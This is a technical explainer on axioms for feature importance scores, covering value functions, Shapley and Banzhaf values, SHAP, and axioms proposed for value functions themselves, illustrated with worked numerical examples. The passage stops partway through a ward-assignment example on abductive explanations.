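# Axioms for feature importance scores: symmetry, triviality, monotonicity and the value of the empty set

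## How a feature importance score is built from a value function

A feature importance score is a number that expresses how much one input of a predictive model matters. The inputs, called features, may be a patient's age and blood pressure, the pixels of an image or the activity levels of a thousand genes. The model uses them to make a prediction, such as the risk of a stroke. Engineers use importance scores to find out which features a model relies on, and biologists use them to decide which genes to test in experiments. There is seldom a right answer to check a score against, so many researchers defend their scores with axioms, which are formal requirements that a sensible score should meet. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, attribute this practice to the difficulty of evaluating scores empirically.

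The best-known axioms come from economics. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied cooperative games, in which players earn a payoff together and must divide it. He listed a few properties of a fair division and proved that exactly one rule has them all. Feature importance uses the same set-up, with the features as the players and the model's prediction or accuracy as the payoff.

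*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Gilad-Bachrach and Obolski, 2022) describes the usual computation in two steps. First, a value function v assigns a real number v(S) to every subset S of the features. The number of subsets grows from eight for three features to more than a billion for thirty. Second, an importance function uses only these values to compute one score for each feature. If the value function gives credit to a feature that the model ignores, no importance function can detect or correct the mistake, because it has no other information.

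Many feature importance methods fit this scheme. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 existing methods by three choices: how a method removes features from the model, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The first two choices fix the value function, and the third is the importance function. Because the choices are separable, the paper could combine them freely to build more than 60 new methods.

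### Three features, eight values

Suppose three features, A, B and C, help predict a yes-or-no outcome. B is an exact duplicate of A. C is useless alone but improves the prediction once A or B is available. Let v(S) be the accuracy gain, in percentage points, of the best predictor using only the features in S over the best guess using no features.

| Subset | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
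|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

In one dataset with these values, A and C are each 0 or 1, decided by independent fair coin flips, and B is a copy of A. The outcome is "yes" with probability 80% when A and C are both 1, 44% when only A is 1, 20% when only C is 1, and 56% when both are 0. The best guess is right 50% of the time with no features or only C, 62% with only A, and 68% with both A and C.

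The marginal contribution of a feature i to a subset S that does not contain i is v(S with i) − v(S), the change in v when i joins S. For feature C, this is 0 when C joins the empty set and 6 when C joins any subset that contains A or B.

### Four importance functions

Harel and colleagues list four common rules for turning such a table into scores.

The bivariate score of a feature is the value of that feature on its own, v({i}). Genome-wide association studies use this approach when they test one genetic variant at a time against a disease. In the example, the scores for A, B and C are 12, 12 and 0. The score misses everything that C adds when combined with other features. In a worse case, an outcome is "yes" if exactly one of two coin flips comes up heads and "no" otherwise. The two flips together predict the outcome perfectly, but each gets a bivariate score of 0 because neither helps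 predict it alone.

Ablation starts from the full set instead and measures how much value is lost when one feature is removed, v(all) − v(all without i). The scores are 0, 0 and 6. Removing only A or only B loses nothing because the other remains, but dropping both because each scores 0 would lose all 18 points.

The Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions over all orders in which the features can be added. With n features the formula is

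score of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that lack i and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A contributes | B contributes | C contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 0 | 6 |
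| A, C, B | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Whichever duplicate is added first receives all the credit, and averaging splits that credit evenly between the duplicates. Each row sums to 18, the value of the full set, and so do the averages.

Marginal Contribution Feature Importance, or MCI, scores a feature by its largest marginal contribution to any subset, rather than its average contribution. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, derived it from axioms meant for explaining data. A contributes most when it joins C with B absent, and B when it joins C with A absent, so the scores for A, B and C are 18, 18 and 6. They add up to 42, far more than the 18 points available, because MCI does not divide a payoff among the features.

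| Importance function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivariate | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| MCI | 18 | 18 | 6 |

Ablation ranks C first, and the other three rules rank it last. Every row uses the same value function, so the disagreement comes from the importance function.

Three of the four rules differ in how much of the joint effects they assign to a single feature. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) splits the value function into pure effects, one for each subset. The effect of a subset is the part of its value that its smaller subsets do not account for. Here A and B have effects of 12 each and C has 0. The pair AB has −12, because the second copy adds nothing to the first. AC and BC have 6 each, and the triple has −6. The bivariate score of A keeps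 only A's own effect, 12. The Shapley value adds an equal share of every joint effect that involves A, which gives 12 − 6 + 3 − 2 = 7. Ablation adds those joint effects in full, which gives 12 − 12 + 6 − 6 = 0.

A bivariate or ablation score requires only two values of v, but an exact Shapley or MCI score generally requires the value of every subset. Software therefore usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature orders.

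### Value functions for a single prediction

A local score explains one prediction, such as a loan refusal, while a global score describes a feature's influence across a population. A feature's local and global scores can differ in sign. In an example from Harel and colleagues, a cancer model has a feature for whether a person carries a lighter. The feature improves predictions on average because it correlates with smoking, but it makes the prediction worse for a nonsmoker who carries a lighter.

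Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so a local value function v(S) needs a stand-in for the features outside S. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) identifies three standard ways to provide one. In what follows, f is the model and x is the input whose prediction needs explaining.

- The baseline value function takes the missing features from one fixed reference input b, such as an all-zero vector or the average case: v(S) = f(x on S, b elsewhere).
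- The marginal expectation, which many papers call interventional, fills the gaps with values from randomly chosen cases in the data and averages the model's output: v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)], where X is a random case.
- The conditional expectation, also called observational, averages the output only over cases that agree with x on S: v(S) = E[f(X) | X = x on S].

Merrick and Taly give a small example in which the difference matters. A moving company scores job applicants on two features, whether they are male and whether they lift well. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The model outputs 1 for men and 0 for women, regardless of how well they lift. Shapley values that explain the score of 1 for a man who lifts well can be computed from any of the three value functions. The baseline row below uses a woman who does not lift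 well as the reference.

| Value function | v(none) | v(male) | v(lifts) | v(both) | Score of "male" | Score of "lifts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Marginal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Lifting gets credit in the conditional row because every applicant who lifts well is a man, so learning that someone lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. An auditor who had only the conditional scores would conclude that the model weighs sex and strength equally, when its output depends only on sex.

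Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional expectations are equal when the features are statistically independent, and that for a linear model the marginal expectation equals the baseline value function with the average input as baseline. Real features are rarely independent, and then each of the three value functions has a defect. The baseline value function depends on a reference input that someone has to choose. Marginal expectations combine feature values that may never occur together, so they can test the model on inputs unlike any in its training data.

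Conditional expectations are hard to estimate. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that computing them directly from the training data can give every feature the same Shapley value, regardless of how the model uses it. This happens when none of the values in x occurs in any other case. Fixing even one feature then leaves only x itself, so every non-empty subset has the value f(x). Smoothing the data reduces this problem, but the scores then depend on how much smoothing the analyst applies.

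Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. The mover example supports this, since changing the value function produces three sets of scores from the same importance function.

### Value functions for a whole population

Global value functions usually measure predictive power. In a general definition from Catav and colleagues, v(S) is the smallest expected loss that any predictor can reach without features, minus the smallest that any predictor can reach with the features in S. Other choices are the accuracy of the best classifier that uses S, its AUC (how reliably it ranks positive cases above negative ones), and the mutual information between the features in S and the outcome (how much the features reveal about the outcome, in bits). All of these describe what some predictor could do with S. To study one finished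 model, an analyst can instead keep it fixed and, as Fumagalli and colleagues do, measure either the variance of its predictions or their expected loss when only the features in S are known.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. If mutual information replaces accuracy on the same coin-flip data, A alone has a value of 0.042 bits, A with C has a value of 0.144 bits, and C alone still has a value of zero. The Shapley scores become 0.038 for A, 0.038 for B and 0.068 for C, so C moves from last place to first. C affects accuracy only where it changes the best guess, but it can affect mutual information by changing the probability of a "yes" even where the best guess stays the same. For example, when A is 1, learning that C is also 1 raises that probability from 62% to 80%.

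### Explaining a model and explaining data

Catav and colleagues combine the local/global distinction with a second one, between understanding a model and understanding the world it predicts. An engineer who checks a model for bugs wants global scores about the model. A customer whose bank refused a loan wants local scores about the model. A scientist looking for genes behind a disease wants global scores about the disease and uses the model only as an instrument. A patient with a CT scan wants to know where the tumour is, which is a local question about the body. Harel and colleagues found no established method for this last kind of question, and they suspect this is because causes are hard to estimate in individual cases.

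The difference is clear when two features are duplicates, as A and B are. Suppose an engineer trains a model on the three features above, and the model uses only A and C. B then has no effect on the model's output, so a score of zero for B correctly describes the model. For the scientist, A and B carry the same information about the outcome, and a difference between their scores only reflects which one the model happened to learn to use.

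Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) link this distinction to the choice between marginal and conditional expectations in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on health-survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Shapley values computed with marginal expectations gave body mass index no importance, while those computed with conditional expectations gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses.

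They argue that each value function suits a different purpose, and they ran a test for each. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their average one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking. This is unsurprising because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that the test produces.

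The other, more informative test used real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, made by summing the expression of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000 and adding noise. For a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the rest, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did. Changing the training method can also spread credit among correlated features. Marginal scores reflected the correlations better with Elastic Net, which shares weight among such features, than with Lasso.

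### Where an axiom can apply

Because a score is built in two steps, an axiom can restrict the value function, the importance function, or both together. The requirement on the empty-set value, usually that v be zero when no feature is known, restricts the value function. Monotonicity in its most common form, that adding a feature never lowers v, also restricts the value function. Symmetry usually restricts the importance function. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), for instance, requires the attribution rule to satisfy symmetry for every value function, though Sundararajan and Najmi state a version for the model itself. Triviality restricts the value function and importance function together, roughly by requiring scores to be non-zero where there is value and zero where there is none.

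Triviality depends on the value function as well as the importance function, because a score of zero means different things under different value functions. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make this point for Shapley values in *Null importance*. A baseline value function ties the score to how the model's formula behaves, a conditional expectation ties it to statistical association, and a value function based on expected loss ties it to predictive usefulness. In the moving company example, "lifts well" is irrelevant under the baseline value function but relevant under the conditional expectation.

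## The view that Shapley's axioms single out one score

The three-feature example ended with four sets of scores for one value function, and the table of values does not determine which set an analyst should report. Supporters of the Shapley value decide by listing a few requirements that any fair division of credit should meet and proving that only the Shapley value meets them all. Anyone who prefers a different score then has to say which requirement to give up.

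The argument goes back to *A value for n-person games*, the 1953 paper in which Shapley asked what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player. He used three axioms, but later authors usually split one of them in two and list four.

### Four axioms and the reasons for them

Let N be the set of n features, let v be a value function whose value on the empty set, v(∅), is 0, and let φ_i(v) be the score of feature i.

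- Efficiency: the scores sum to the value of the full set, Σ φ_i(v) = v(N).
- Equal treatment: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every subset S that contains neither i nor j, then φ_i(v) = φ_j(v).
- Null player: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every subset S, then φ_i(v) = 0.
- Additivity: φ_i(v + w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w), where v + w is the value function that assigns v(S) + w(S) to each subset S.

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to a definite quantity. If a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30% and the average risk is 10%, the scores of the applicant's features must add up to exactly 20 percentage points. MCI fails this requirement, since its scores summed to 42 points for a gain of 18.

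An example from Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, shows the appeal of equal treatment and the null-player axiom. A parliament has 100 seats and needs 51 votes to pass a law. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold a single seat each. A coalition wins exactly when it includes two of the three largest parties, so the party with 5 seats can turn defeat into victory as often as a party with 46. Equal treatment therefore gives these three parties the same share of power, and each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The one-seat parties never change a result, so the null-player axiom gives them nothing. The same reasoning applied to models makes a feature's score depend on what the feature does to v, not on its name or units.

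Additivity is harder to defend on grounds of fairness. Serrano says it has "lower normative content" than the other axioms and describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, finds the case for the other three axioms convincing but expects some people to reject additivity.

Additivity has a justification for models that it lacks for parliaments, because many models are sums. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and its baseline, marginal and conditional value functions are the sums of the corresponding functions for the trees. Under additivity, the scores for the whole model are then the sums of the scores for its trees. TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for tree models, works through the trees one at a time, and Sarpong and Commey give a running time proportional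 to the number of trees. This justification is weaker for global scores based on the accuracy of the best predictor, because adding models together does not add their accuracies.

Shapley's original list had no separate null-player axiom. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics explains in *Shapley value*, his efficiency axiom required the scores in T to sum to v(T) for every set T such that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for all S. If feature i is a null player, both the full set N and N without i satisfy this condition, and they have the same value. The scores in the two sets therefore have the same sum, so the score of i is zero.

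### Why only one score meets all four

The proof starts from simple value functions called unanimity games. For a non-empty set T of features, the unanimity game u_T is 1 for every subset that contains all of T and 0 for every other subset. For instance, u_AC describes a prediction that improves by one point exactly when both A and C are available.

In the value function c·u_T, where c is any number, a feature outside T never changes the value, so the null-player axiom gives it a score of zero. Any two features in T are interchangeable, because adding one without the other leaves T incomplete. Equal treatment therefore gives all members of T the same score. By efficiency the scores sum to c, so each member of T must get c/|T|.

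Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of such games, in exactly one way. Endriss builds the sum from the bottom up. The coefficient of a single feature is its value alone, and the coefficient of a larger set T is

c_T = v(T) − (the sum of c_R over all non-empty proper subsets R of T).

These coefficients are the pure effects from the earlier comparison of importance functions. For example, the formula gives 18 − (12 + 12 + 0 − 12 + 6 + 6) = −6 for the full set. Dividing each coefficient equally among the members of its set gives the following shares.

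| Set T | Coefficient c_T | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | −12 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| AC | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| BC | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ABC | −6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | 18 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

By additivity, the scores for v must be the column sums, 7, 7 and 4, since v is the sum of the seven games. In general, φ_i(v) is the sum of c_T/|T| over all sets T that contain i.

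So at most one importance function satisfies the four axioms, and it remains to check that the Shapley value does.

- In any order of arrival the marginal contributions sum to v(N), so their averages do too.
- If i and j are interchangeable, swapping their places in an order swaps their contributions, so they have the same average.
- A null player contributes zero in every order.
- A feature's marginal contribution in v + w is the sum of its contributions in v and in w.

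Serrano calls the theorem surprising because the only rule that satisfies the axioms is an average of marginal contributions, even though only the null-player axiom involves marginal contributions.

That average also gives redundant features some credit, which many people find reasonable. In Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, some traders own a left glove, others own a right glove, and a pair sells for one dollar. With one left glove and two right gloves, the Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove about 67 cents and the other two about 17 cents each. In a competitive market, the right gloves would sell for nothing because one of them is always left over. Ablation likewise gives duplicate features no credit, which is why A and B got zero.

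### What happens without one of the axioms

The proof uses all four axioms, and each excludes rules that the other three allow. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* make this point for the null-player, symmetry and additivity axioms. The example gives one such rule for each axiom.

| Rule | A | B | C | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contributions in the fixed order A, B, C | 12 | 0 | 6 | Equal treatment |
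| Equal shares of v(N) for all features | 6 | 6 | 6 | Null player |
| Equal shares of v(N) for all features that are not null players | 6 | 6 | 6 | Additivity |
| Banzhaf value | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | Efficiency |

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every subset. Feature A contributes 12, 0, 18 and 0 to the four subsets that lack it, so its score is 7.5. The three features' scores sum to 19.5, more than the 18 points available.

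The two equal-share rules agree here only because the example has no null player. If a fourth feature D were a null player, sharing equally among all features would give each of the four 4.5, while sharing only among the features that aren't null players would still give A, B and C 6 each.

The most troublesome alternative to the Shapley value divides v(N) equally among the features that are not null players. It agrees with the Shapley value on every unanimity game and satisfies efficiency, equal treatment and the null-player axiom for every value function, so only additivity excludes it. The uniqueness of the Shapley value thus depends on the axiom that its supporters find hardest to justify. This is one reason many of them prefer a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young, which replaces additivity and the null-player axiom with strong monotonicity.

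### Monotone value functions and other restrictions

Many global value functions are monotone, because the best predictor can always ignore an extra feature and so never loses accuracy when one becomes available. An analyst who uses only such functions may want to impose the axioms only on them. The proof above then has a gap, because the piece −12·u_AB falls from 0 to −12 when A and B are both present. A rule defined only for monotone value functions gives that piece no scores, so additivity cannot apply to it. Endriss has a similar problem with non-negative value functions and drops the restriction during the proof.

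Lifting it is unnecessary. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives

v + 12·u_AB + 6·u_ABC = 12·u_A + 12·u_B + 6·u_AC + 6·u_BC.

Every term and every sum of these terms is now monotone, so additivity applies to both sides. For feature A, the equation gives φ_A(v) + 6 + 2 = 12 + 3, so φ_A(v) = 7. The same calculation gives φ_B(v) = 7. For C, the equation gives φ_C(v) + 0 + 2 = 3 + 3, so φ_C(v) = 4. The same step works for any monotone v, since only finitely many coefficients are negative.

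Uniqueness can fail under other restrictions on the games. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that Shapley's axioms single out his value on monotone games but not on strictly monotone ones, where every added feature raises the value. A strictly monotone game has no null players, so the null-player axiom holds trivially, and giving every feature v(N)/n also satisfies all four axioms. The theorem therefore needs a class that includes games with useless features, even if every feature in the analyst's own data is useful.

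Shapley proved uniqueness for superadditive games, in which two groups with no common members are always worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate worths. Duplicate features violate this condition. In the example, A and B are worth 12 each alone but only 12 together, so Shapley's original theorem does not cover it. Dubey's *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) gave a simpler proof that covers all games.

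Dubey also showed that the axioms don't single out one score on monotone games whose only values are 0 and 1. Such a game might represent whether a subset of features is enough to settle a yes-or-no decision. If two of these games each give the full set a value of 1, their sum gives it a value of 2 and is outside the class, so additivity doesn't apply to them. After modifying one axiom, Dubey showed that the Shapley value is the only score that satisfies them all.

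Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine the scores for a value function v even if they hold only for the subgames of v and the games formed by adding and subtracting these subgames. A subgame is v restricted to a subset of the features. This result considerably weakens the objection that an analyst with one value function has no interest in how a rule scores thousands of others, because these games are much closer to her problem than arbitrary ones. She still has to accept additivity across them.

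### From regression to SHAP

The use of the Shapley value to analyze predictive models began in statistics. In 2001 Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied it to linear regression with correlated predictors, where individual coefficients are hard to interpret. Their method trains a separate model on every subset of the features, so each new feature doubles the number of models to train.

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko avoided retraining by keeping one trained model and filling in the missing features with values from the training data. They also sampled feature subsets instead of going through them all. Their scores for a single prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's expected output. Sarpong and Commey credit them with using Shapley's approach to explain individual predictions before SHAP, the method that later made this popular.

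The axioms became the main argument for the Shapley value in Lundberg and Lee's *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). They required efficiency, equal treatment and strong monotonicity, and cited Young's theorem that only the Shapley value has all three properties. They justified each property in terms of models. Efficiency makes the explanation match the predicted value. Equal treatment gives features that contribute equally the same effect. Strong monotonicity means that if observing a feature raises one model's output more than another's in every situation, the feature's score should not be lower for the first model.

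A year later Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They considered every explanation of the form

g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1·z_1 + … + φ_n·z_n,

where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods have this form, among them LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complex model's behaviour near one input, and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee then stated three properties:

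- Local accuracy: when all the features are present, g equals the model's prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions stay the same or rise, its score does not fall.

Local accuracy is the same as efficiency, and consistency is the same as strong monotonicity. Missingness is weaker than the null-player axiom because it does not cover a feature that is present but has no effect. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 list leaves out equal treatment, which they mistakenly considered redundant. They stated a theorem that only Shapley values have the three properties, and concluded that any other method of this form must violate local accuracy or consistency.

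That conclusion also gave them a way to improve LIME. LIME switches features on and off, records the model's outputs, and fits g by weighted regression, with weights that its designers chose by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the regression return Shapley values. A subset with s of the n features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match v exactly at both.

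With three features, the other six subsets all have a weight of 1/3. For the running example, the regression therefore finds the three scores that sum to 18 and minimize the squared error in predicting the values of those six subsets. These scores are 7, 7 and 4. They give the best additive fit under those weights, but the fit is not close, since it predicts 11 for A and C together when their value is 18.

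In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee explained a decision tree with ten features using both their own weights and LIME's, and the two sets of weights gave some features effects in opposite directions. This is evidence that the choice of weights matters in practice and needs a justification, but not that the Shapley weights are correct. Lundberg and Lee relied on the axioms for that.

In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey still present the theorem in this way. They also favor axioms because a statement such as "this method satisfies efficiency" is a theorem about the method, so no new dataset or model can overturn it. They add that the theorem holds once the analyst has fixed a value function, a condition that short accounts of SHAP often omit. In the moving company example, each of the three pairs of scores is the only one that satisfies the four axioms for its own value function, and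 the axioms give no reason to prefer one value function to another.

### Which properties this literature accepts

The table compares Shapley's list, in its four-axiom form, with the list that Lundberg and Lee took from Young in 2016. A property "follows" if the other axioms on the list imply it.

| Property | Shapley's list | Young's list |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Axiom | Axiom |
| Symmetry, as equal treatment | Axiom | Axiom |
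| Triviality: a null player scores zero | Axiom | Follows |
| Triviality: a subset with non-zero value contains a feature with a non-zero score | Not required | Not required |
| Additivity | Axiom | Follows |
| Strong monotonicity | Follows | Axiom |
| Zero empty-set value | Part of the definition of a game | Part of the definition of a game |
| Monotone value function | Not required | Not required |

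Game theorists rarely defend setting the value of the empty set to zero, because they treat it as a convention. *Advances in Value Theory* assumes it when introducing the notation. The convention needs a small adjustment for a model's predictions, since the expected output with no features known is seldom zero. In the moving company example, it was 0.9 under both the marginal and conditional expectations. SHAP assigns this expected output to the constant φ_0 and divides only the difference v(N) − v(∅) among the features.

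Monotone value functions are a special class in this literature. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) defines a game as any real-valued function on the subsets of players with v(∅) = 0, and introduces monotone games separately. Local explanations need value functions that can decrease. For example, a normal blood pressure reading lowers a patient's predicted risk of stroke, so the value function falls when that feature is added. The feature then gets a negative score, which the patient's doctor wants to see.

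## The view that the value function needs axioms of its own

Shapley's axioms apply only after someone has chosen a value function. Some researchers therefore conclude that the value function needs axioms too, so that an analyst can derive it instead of picking one.

Two groups have proposed axioms for the value function itself, for different reasons. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) object that existing value functions respect either the model or the data, but not both. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) object that standard scores can contradict a logical analysis of which features a prediction depends on.

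### Seven axioms for a model and its data

Yeh and colleagues looked for a value function that respects both the model and the data. Their function depends on the model f, the input x to be explained, a baseline x′, and the data density p, which measures how common each kind of input is. They propose seven axioms.

- Linearity: v(S) is linear in f and in p. For example, if f is the sum of two models, v(S) is the sum of their values.
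- Symmetry: if swapping features i and j changes nothing in f, p, x or x′, then v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither. This is one of several forms of symmetry for models.
- Dummy: if neither f nor p depends on feature i, then v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S).
- Null: v(∅) depends only on f(x′) and p(x′).
- Efficiency: v(N) − v(∅) = f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′).
- Set relevance: v(S) depends only on how f and p behave on inputs that agree with x on S.
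- Robustness: there is a constant T such that, if two models f₁ and f₂ satisfy |f₁ − f₂| × p ≤ ε at every input, their values v(S) differ by at most T × ε.

Some of the names come from Shapley's list, but these axioms restrict v, while Shapley's restrict the scores.

Robustness, the least familiar of the seven, requires two models to have similar value functions if they differ a lot only on rare inputs. If ε is 0.01, the models may differ by a full point wherever the density is 0.01 or less. The baseline value function is not robust because it may evaluate the model at an input that almost never occurs.

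More surprisingly, conditional expectations fail it too. Yeh and colleagues compare the model f(x) = x₁ with one that also adds a constant C when x₂ has one very rare value. For an input with that value, conditioning on x₂ leaves only cases where the models disagree, so the value of x₂ alone changes by C, however rare those cases are.

### Why only one value function remains

Let m be the mixed input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from x′. Yeh and colleagues prove that the seven axioms hold only for

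v(S) = f(m) × p(m).

This function, called the joint baseline value function, is the baseline value function multiplied by the density at the mixed input.

1. Replace f and p with versions f′ and p′ that overwrite the features in S with their values from x before doing anything else. Nothing changes on inputs that already agree with x on S, so by set relevance v(S) stays the same.
2. The new functions ignore the features in S. By the dummy axiom, removing these features from S one at a time leaves the value unchanged, so v(S) equals the value of the empty set under f′ and p′.
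3. By the null axiom, this value depends only on f′(x′) and p′(x′). Overwriting the features in S turns x′ into m, so these two numbers are f(m) and p(m).
4. By linearity, doubling either number doubles the value. Hence v(S) = C × f(m) × p(m) for some constant C.
5. Efficiency requires C = 1.

The proof doesn't use symmetry or robustness, which hold automatically for the product. Without efficiency, the value function is still unique up to the constant C.

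Step 4 relies on a strong form of linearity. A doubled density is no longer a probability density, so the axiom has to cover functions p that no dataset could have. In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues state linearity in p only for mixtures, whose weights sum to 1. The ordinary baseline value function satisfies this weaker version because it ignores p. It also satisfies symmetry, dummy, null and set relevance, so only efficiency and robustness can exclude it. Efficiency already contains the product f × p, so an analyst who wants scores that explain f alone has little reason to accept that axiom.

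Yeh and colleagues also show how axioms for the two steps combine. If v satisfies the dummy axiom and the importance function satisfies the null-player axiom, then a feature that neither f nor p uses gets a score of zero. Linearity and symmetry carry over to the scores in the same way. They point out that the same argument applies to the Banzhaf value, for the properties it shares with the Shapley value.

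### What the scores add up to

Shapley scores for the joint baseline value function sum to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), which can be very different from f(x) − f(x′). Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of default for a loan applicant and a 10% risk for the baseline applicant. If the densities at these two inputs are 0.02 and 0.10, the scores sum to 0.006 − 0.010 = −0.004. The total is negative, even though the applicant's predicted risk is higher than the baseline's, because applicants like her are rarer than applicants like the baseline.

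The moving company model, which outputs 1 for men and 0 for women, shows what happens to individual features. The applicant is again a man who lifts well, and the baseline is a woman who does not.

| Features from the applicant | Mixed input | f | p | v = f × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | woman, does not lift well | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| male | man, does not lift well | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| lifts | woman, lifts well | 0 | 0 | 0 |
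| both | man, lifts well | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Male" scores 0.45 and "lifts" scores 0.05. The model doesn't use lifting, but lifting gets a nonzero score because men who lift well are slightly more common than men who don't. The dummy axiom allows this because it requires a zero score only for features that are irrelevant to both the model and the data.

The joint baseline helps if the model behaves oddly for women who lift well, a group absent from the data. If the model outputs 1 for them, the joint baseline scores stay the same because p is zero for that group, but the ordinary baseline scores change from 1.00 and 0.00 to 0.50 and 0.50.

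Yeh and colleagues tested their function on an image classifier for 50 ImageNet classes. They deleted the pixels with the highest Shapley scores first and measured how quickly the model's output f and the product f × p fell. The table gives the area under each curve, averaged over 50 images. A smaller area means a faster fall, which is the usual sign of a good ranking.

| Value function | Area for f × p | Area for f |
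|---|---|---|
| Joint baseline | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Baseline | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional | 0.348 | 0.556 |

The joint baseline function performs best on f × p, and the ordinary baseline function performs best on f. Each does best on the quantity its own scores add up to, so the test can't show which quantity should be explained. The conditional function, which Yeh and colleagues estimated with a separate neural network, performs worst on both.

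It also took the longest to prepare. Training that network took 2,976 seconds, compared with 74 seconds for the classifier that estimated p by learning to tell real images from artificial ones. On census data, the joint baseline scores barely changed between models that agreed on almost all real people, while scores from the other kinds of value function changed considerably.

### Features that guarantee a prediction

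The second programme comes from researchers in automated reasoning, who use logic to prove facts about a model's behaviour. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, give an example with three yes-or-no features and four classes, which can be read as a hospital's rule for assigning patients to wards. All children go to ward 1. Adults with an injury go to ward 3, adults with a fever but no injury go to ward 2, and all other adults go to ward 0. The patient in question is a child with no fever and no injury.

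An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed. Here the only one contains just "child". A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. For this patient, "child" is relevant, while "fever" and "injury" are irrelevant.

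Standard SHAP scores treat the ward numbers as quantities. If all eight combinations of features are equally likely, the features are independent, so the marginal and conditional expectations agree. The table gives the expected ward number when only some of the child's features are known.

| Known features | Expected ward number |
|---|---|
| none | 1.5 |
| child | 1 |
| fever | 1.25 |
| injury | 1 |
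| child, fever | 1 |
| child, injury | 1 |
| fever, injury | 0.5 |
| all three | 1 |

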